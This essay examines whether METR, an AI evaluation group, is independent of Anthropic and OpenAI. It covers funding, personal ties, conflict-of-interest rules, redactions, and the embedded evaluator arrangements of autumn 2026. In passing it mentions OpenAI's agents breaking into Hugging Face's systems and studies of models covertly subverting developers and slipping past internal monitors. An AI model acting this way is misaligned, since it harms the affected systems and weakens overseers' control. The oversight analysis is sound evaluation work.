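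But METR has not yet had to publish the most difficult finding, that Anthropic was running an unacceptable risk. In its reviews of October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, it agreed that the overall risk was low or very low, and it may have been right each time. The reviews therefore can't show whether METR would publish such a finding, or whether Anthropic would have allowed it to while Anthropic held a veto. The effect of an unused veto is also hard to assess, because reviewers who know about it may choose their words more carefully from the start.

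METR's private exchanges with Anthropic make it harder for outsiders to judge its verdicts. METR was usually open about when it relied on Anthropic's answers, and several of those answers were embarrassing enough to suggest that the company was trying to be honest. But an honest company can still be wrong about its own models, as Anthropic was in its first answer about training pressure. METR would have repeated the error if it had accepted that answer.

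Anthropic can also decline METR's advice without giving a reason. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic said its conclusions depended on the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, since another company might supervise the model less carefully. It left this condition out of the Opus 4.6 report. METR objected that the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the condition failed, but Anthropic still omitted the condition from the revised report it sent in March. METR could only list the omission as a significant issue.

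METR's reviews also leave out some of the dangers that Anthropic assesses. The August report covered four, and METR reviewed the sections on two of them, misalignment and automated research. In the section on known types of chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its protective filters.

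## Funding, staff and personal ties between METR and the developers

Critics doubt that METR would publish a finding that could seriously damage a developer. They point to its funding, its staff's past jobs, and its place in a small social circle that includes many employees of the developers.

### METR's donors

METR is funded mostly by donations. It received its first large institutional funding through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and announced that support in October 2024. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

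METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees has become more important as they have become richer. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic wanted reviewers without connections that could create even the appearance of a conflict. He expected them to be hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading, which will make it easier for staff to use them to fund donations. METR's rule addresses the problem Karnofsky described, though as stated it does not mention former employees or outside investors.

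AI developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they meter and sell the use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) objected that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that an organization taking millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent. The objection is partly right, because METR uses some of the tokens for research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. But METR also has to use a model to test it, and inspectors aren't normally expected to buy what they inspect. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for much of the public model use it now gets free, but it could not buy access to unreleased models.

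Other evaluation organizations consider fees acceptable. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argued that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, using larger, well-established industries as its model.

### Money at one remove

Some of METR's money may still come indirectly from people with a stake in the developers. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose primary funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Center before METR separated from the center, apparently with about $1.5 million in 2022.

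METR seems to have mostly ended that relationship. But according to Gyges, METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a program at the research organization RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admitted having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total.

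In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) described a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluation organizations, and staff move freely among all of them. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

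In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, The Next Web's Stan (2026) concluded that outside scrutiny of AI companies was starting to depend on the companies' own valuations. Stan's example was Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and that OpenAI had brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face incident. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares.

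This funding seems to have little influence on any particular review. A foundation several steps removed from Anthropic would have trouble getting METR to soften a paragraph in a report, and METR has many other donors. The effect on the field could be larger. If most of the money for evaluation comes from people who made their fortunes in AI, groups that want to stop the industry may find it harder to raise funds than groups that want it to test its models carefully.

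### Former colleagues and a shared office

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding what became METR. When she left, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, but later legal advice suggested it was probably unenforceable. She has since sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work.

More recently, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026. Karnofsky went the other way, from advising ARC Evals to working on Anthropic's policy.

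METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, praised METR for its candor but thought it had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the firm under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself from dealing with Anthropic if it followed the accountants' rules.

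Karnofsky has the closest family tie to Anthropic's leadership. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. Karnofsky has never run METR, but he co-wrote the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed, and METR depended on Anthropic for access.

### Paul Christiano's positions

Paul Christiano has held positions at or over both of the companies METR works with most, and in the government that tests their models.

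| Period | Position |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Led alignment research at OpenAI |
| From 2021 | Founded and led the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began |
| 2023 to April 2024 | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| From April 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| From September 2026 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, including its Safety and Security Committee |

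The overlap was greatest in September 2023, when Anthropic named Christiano as one of the trust's first trustees. He helped design the general idea of an RSP, advised the group that tested Anthropic's model, and belonged to a body with a say over Anthropic's own RSP. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so the problem concerned loyalty and judgment.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remained a senior technical adviser to the US government, but the foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, since someone who helps oversee OpenAI could have reasons to favor or disfavor its competitors.

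In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano said the appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior they could verify. In the comments, he said he held no OpenAI shares and had held none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021.

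One commenter had resigned from Constellation over the appointment. This commenter considered Christiano's worldview the biggest single influence on the center's strategy, and thought that joining OpenAI's board committed Christiano to not speaking honestly about AI companies. Another commenter doubted that Christiano was still so influential, and had the impression that he had largely stopped taking part in Constellation's discussions when he joined the government.

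Most of Christiano's roles since 2021 have involved restraining AI companies, not selling their products. But he has been involved in the outside tests, the governance of two competitors, and the government's evaluations. If he made a mistake, such as misjudging which dangers matter most, the same mistake could appear in several supposedly separate checks.

### What the critics said in 2024 and 2026

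People began to doubt METR's independence soon after it was founded. In 2024, readers of an effective altruism forum discussed whether METR could be the independent organization that Anthropic had promised would evaluate its models. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One reader pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants and Karnofsky's marriage. Another wrote that METR could not accurately be called independent, but that no other candidate was better placed.

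By September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, according to Axios's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics had singled out individuals at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism. Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Christiano.

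METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. This answers the most serious version of the charge, that an investigator was examining a company while married to a member of the board that controlled it. The reply does not include the date when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the appointment. The public would need that date to rule out a conflict, because a prospective appointment can create one too.

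The White House's position was rather inconsistent. It wanted the industry to police itself, and an official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise. But if friendship with a company's staff makes an evaluator untrustworthy, the company's own staff should be even less trustworthy.

The proposed alternatives also had conflicts of interest. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, which would give the job to competitors. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack.

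Companies and safety officials defended the evaluators by arguing that AI research has always been a small field and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This defense has some merit, since evaluators could hardly have questioned OpenAI about its training methods without knowing how such training works.

But scarcity may be a weaker excuse than it sounds. In an online discussion of METR's hiring, someone who helped choose its staff wrote that only two or three of its employees at the time had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. A reader disputed the impression this gave, having recognized about half the names from years around the field. Both could be right. METR can evidently train people who are new to this work, but it seems to find many of them in the same social circle.

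### METR's conflict-of-interest policy

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. To decide which conflicts matter, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have materially less trust in the result.

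The main weakness of this test is that METR applies it to itself. People who have shared an office and a social life with AI company employees for years may underestimate how those ties look to an outsider. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results, which would address this weakness and cost little relative to METR's budget.

METR also fills in a checklist from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The forum is a group of twelve research organizations. On the checklist, METR reports whether anyone working on an evaluation is simultaneously working for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that this misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. The journal PNAS, by contrast,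 treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Both gaps have affected METR's work. Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the *Frontier Risk Report*'s checklist. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment but disclosed the talks elsewhere in the assessment, and Bak-Coleman cited them from there.

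The job talks don't seem to have produced a result favorable to Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Still, someone hoping for a job at a company has a reason to avoid annoying it. Disclosure lets readers discount that person's work as a whole, but they cannot tell which sentences to discount.

When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panelist with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. This keeps the panelist's expertise while limiting the conflict of interest. METR could do something similar by letting staff who used to work at a company, or are seeking a job there, explain its systems to their colleagues, and having other people write the conclusions. This would be harder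 in an organization of about 35 people than in a medical association, though METR has the money to grow.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well, but its operational independence is more doubtful because its best-known work requires continuing access to Anthropic's unreleased models and private records.

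### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on whether ties to AI companies change what evaluators report. The best evidence from other fields concerns pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private firm measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor known for strictness could expect to lose customers.

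*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the regulator's help, in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

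Audit reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors found that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

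In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall.

METR's funding resembles the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, because its donors pay for its work whatever it finds. But just as factories chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system, Anthropic decides whether to give METR access and could give it to someone else next year. METR has admitted that it depends on good working relationships with companies. Losing access would hurt an evaluator of unreleased models about as much as losing a customer hurt an auditor in Gujarat.

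The effect measured in the Gujarat trial may not be the same size for METR. Auditors in Gujarat were selling a routine service to customers who mostly wanted a certificate, whereas METR's donors and staff want it to find dangers, and its reputation depends on doing so. There is no sign that METR has falsified anything. The trial also changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, mostly at the same time, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. It did not test the effects of friendships, marriages or shared offices, which are the subject of many complaints about METR.

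Repeat measurements, like a second technician putting a probe in the same chimney, would be difficult to copy in AI evaluation because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to hide its aims. They could at least check the same facts, such as how many test runs involved cheating or what a private report said about the speed of research. For this, a second group would need the same access as METR. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the group, and its members would come from outside METR's social circle.

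Random assignment would require more evaluators than now exist, and someone with the authority to assign them. Factories in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because it went to a regulator that could punish them. The Illinois law will provide some of that authority from 2028, but if it lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, the result will be closer to Gujarat's old system than METR's current arrangements are.

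## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026

Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host teams of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. METR published the first results on November 5.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment both during and after training. Amodei named METR as a suitable group and committed Anthropic to providing this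 access whether or not other companies did.

Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it trains one, so a company could announce a slowdown and keep training models in private.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would do the same. Competition led OpenAI to match a rival's promise in less than two weeks, though developers have often cited competition as a reason to loosen their safety policies.

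Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. This was a much weaker commitment than Amodei and Altman had made. A company could arguably meet it by letting an outside group test a finished model for a few days, as developers had been doing since 2023.

### METR's terms

On October 14, METR published its approach to risk assessment, including its rules on openness. A company may still remove non-public information from a report, but METR may tell readers that the company has done so and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. METR puts this statement at the top of the report.

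These terms are better than most METR had accepted before. Some earlier terms let a company block METR's conclusions or veto an entire review.

The new terms do more to protect METR's right to state a conclusion than to protect readers' ability to check it. A company can comply fully while removing nearly all the evidence, as long as it lets METR say that evidence was removed. Three weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most important.

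### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in the company's offices on equipment it supplied. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is sensible because METR reviews the company's risk assessments. For its earlier reviews, METR mostly worked from documents and answers that Anthropic sent. Evaluators who can use the company's tools are more likely to find evidence that its staff overlooked or chose to withhold.

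METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that both organizations know in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. The categories would restrain Anthropic more if someone else made that decision.

Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public has to trust the evaluators wherever Anthropic keeps the evidence secret, which makes METR's ties to the company more important.

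Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, the model-sharing company whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic says its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited publishing rights. This may be enough for a specialist group that tests one kind of safeguard, but it means no other group can check METR's conclusions by reviewing the same records.

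Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned on the day of the announcement that access alone would not make an evaluation credible. As EconoTimes reported, she said evaluators need expertise suited to the system, inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also said a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one, so evaluators who test only the model may misjudge the agent a company uses.

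### OpenAI's agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI gives each group what it considers necessary for an agreed assessment, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

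Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection, and to list the questions it could not answer.

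METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and can sample from checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and examine what the monitors flagged. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in those systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected production, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to a report on the exercise.

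Goodfire's work is harder to call outside scrutiny. Its interpretability researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is poorly placed to judge OpenAI in public while working as its contractor, especially if OpenAI recently tried to buy it.

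The published details of Apollo's agreement allow a fairly close comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Materials relevant to four agreed claims |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
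| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Explanation of redactions | METR may say whether they affect its findings | Apollo may explain how they affect its findings and readers' ability to judge them |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attestation puts the company on record, much as METR's assurance checklists did, and the restriction keeps evaluators from publishing rumors. But if an employee told Apollo about an undocumented problem, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

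Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but argued that they did not meet Altman's September 12 promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz thought plausible, and did not mention Altman's promise. He took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the promise, though he hoped it would use the pilot as a step toward fuller access. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

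The criticism is fair. Someone with an employee's access can notice a problem in another team's work and ask about it, while Apollo is limited to its four claims and METR to one training run. An evaluator that agrees on the questions beforehand is unlikely to discover a danger that the company has not thought of or does not want examined. Still, OpenAI is letting METR experiment on models in training, which METR did not do in its first assessment at Anthropic.

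### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

The first report from embedded evaluators was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. If each model helps build a better successor, progress could become too fast for anyone to test the models properly. METR's findings bear on a threshold in Anthropic's policy, and it published a review of the company's own assessment the same day. However, it did not set out to do the jobs in Amodei's essay, such as verifying safety practices or reporting incidents.

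The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over those eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and training compute. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

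Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reported that METR got more access than it had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company long before the public hears of it, if the public ever does. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's measurements.

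The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
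| Results under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The result also depends on how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks. Different assumptions about this produced estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.

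METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models scoring so high that further improvement is hard to measure.

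METR based its overall judgment on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with a clearly stated problem and an answer that can be graded. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work. AP (2026) simplified the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

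### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress by October 2026. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute, but thought that others had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas.

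In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The company's overall progress sped up much less, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may wait days for computing power and then yield nothing useful. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might come soon.

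### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

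METR said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this assessment, whereas the arrangement the company announced in October allowed redactions only in limited categories. The work had started two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next METR report from inside Anthropic will be the first good evidence of how the company applies those categories, since Apollo's experience at OpenAI will not settle that.

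Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. There are good safety as well as commercial reasons to withhold such details, since faster rivals would put more pressure on everyone. But the same reasoning could be used to withhold nearly anything that explains how AI accelerates research, which METR was there to study.

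METR did not endorse the redactions. It published a complaint that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, and noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also stopped one part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This information is commercially sensitive, but it would be one of the clearest tests of whether a company that talks about safety puts resources into it.

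### What a reader can check

Readers can examine METR's reasoning about the index and see how much the answer changes with the method. They can also test Anthropic's released models and compare the scores with those of other companies' models.

Researchers who see only public models cannot reach METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at those models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. They also raise the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in an earlier system card. METR's chart includes these models, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests.

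The 80 percent attributed to AI is even harder to check, because it depends on how METR weighed competing explanations and some of the evidence is secret. Readers also have to take on trust METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from accelerating further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz understood METR to have found none that would. Whether research can accelerate further may matter more than its current speed, since a company that stays at twice its old rate is much less alarming than one that soon reaches ten times that rate.

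Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get a report. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should see the unredacted report. Even a private reading by people who don't need Anthropic's goodwill would provide a check on METR's judgment without giving competitors the details.

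### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Evaluators and bank supervisors both work on the premises and see records that the public cannot, but American law also requires a bank to hand over the records its supervisors ask for, and lets them fine it, restrict its business or remove its executives. A bank could not have dropped part of an examination midway, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power.

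Gyges raised this objection in September, before the team's arrival became public, arguing that METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic and that the company could revoke any authority METR had there. Gyges suspected that the proposal was an attempt to avoid real oversight.

METR lists 27 people as technical staff, so a team of six is equivalent to more than a fifth of them, and METR has also agreed to work inside OpenAI. By comparison, the largest American banks have each had dozens of resident examiners. Six people could study one question at Anthropic thoroughly, but they could hardly verify all its safety practices, follow up every incident and assess its training processes at the same time. METR could hire more people with its new funding, but it cannot give itself legal powers.

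Bank examiners have not always been tough on banks, despite their legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and it has more to lose from a quarrel than a bank examiner does because it can't come back with a legal order.

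Bank supervisors also have some protections that METR lacks. Federal law bars certain senior examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they supervised. The member of METR's team who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it. Having a colleague without the conflict review that person's work was a reasonable precaution, but no rule prevented Anthropic from making the offer.

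METR publishes its findings under its own name, which makes it more useful to the public in one respect than bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. But METR's only power is to persuade people through what it publishes. It therefore loses more when a company redacts its evidence than a bank supervisor would, because a supervisor can act on evidence that nobody else will ever see.

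The best reply to Gyges is that no outside group had seen this much before. METR called its access to Anthropic's research data "unprecedented", and Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company harshly, praised it for allowing the investigation. In 2023, METR could not test the final version of GPT-4. In autumn 2026, it could publish an estimate based on unreleased models and complain about Anthropic's redactions, and Anthropic could not stop it from doing either.

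The access also seems to have changed the evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the evaluators expected a small effect and reported a large one, their finding is less likely to reflect their own expectations. Mowshowitz thought they should have believed in a large effect earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. But a company's description of its own progress can be marketing, and an outside group that had seen the internal data was much better placed to confirm it.

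This reply shows that METR can inform the public, which is less than Amodei claimed when he compared it with a bank supervisor. If METR had found that Anthropic was devoting almost no computing power to safety, it could have published that conclusion, and the company could have ignored it. METR did not get to finish its check on computing power. A legal right to see the records would have let it do so even if Anthropic objected. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
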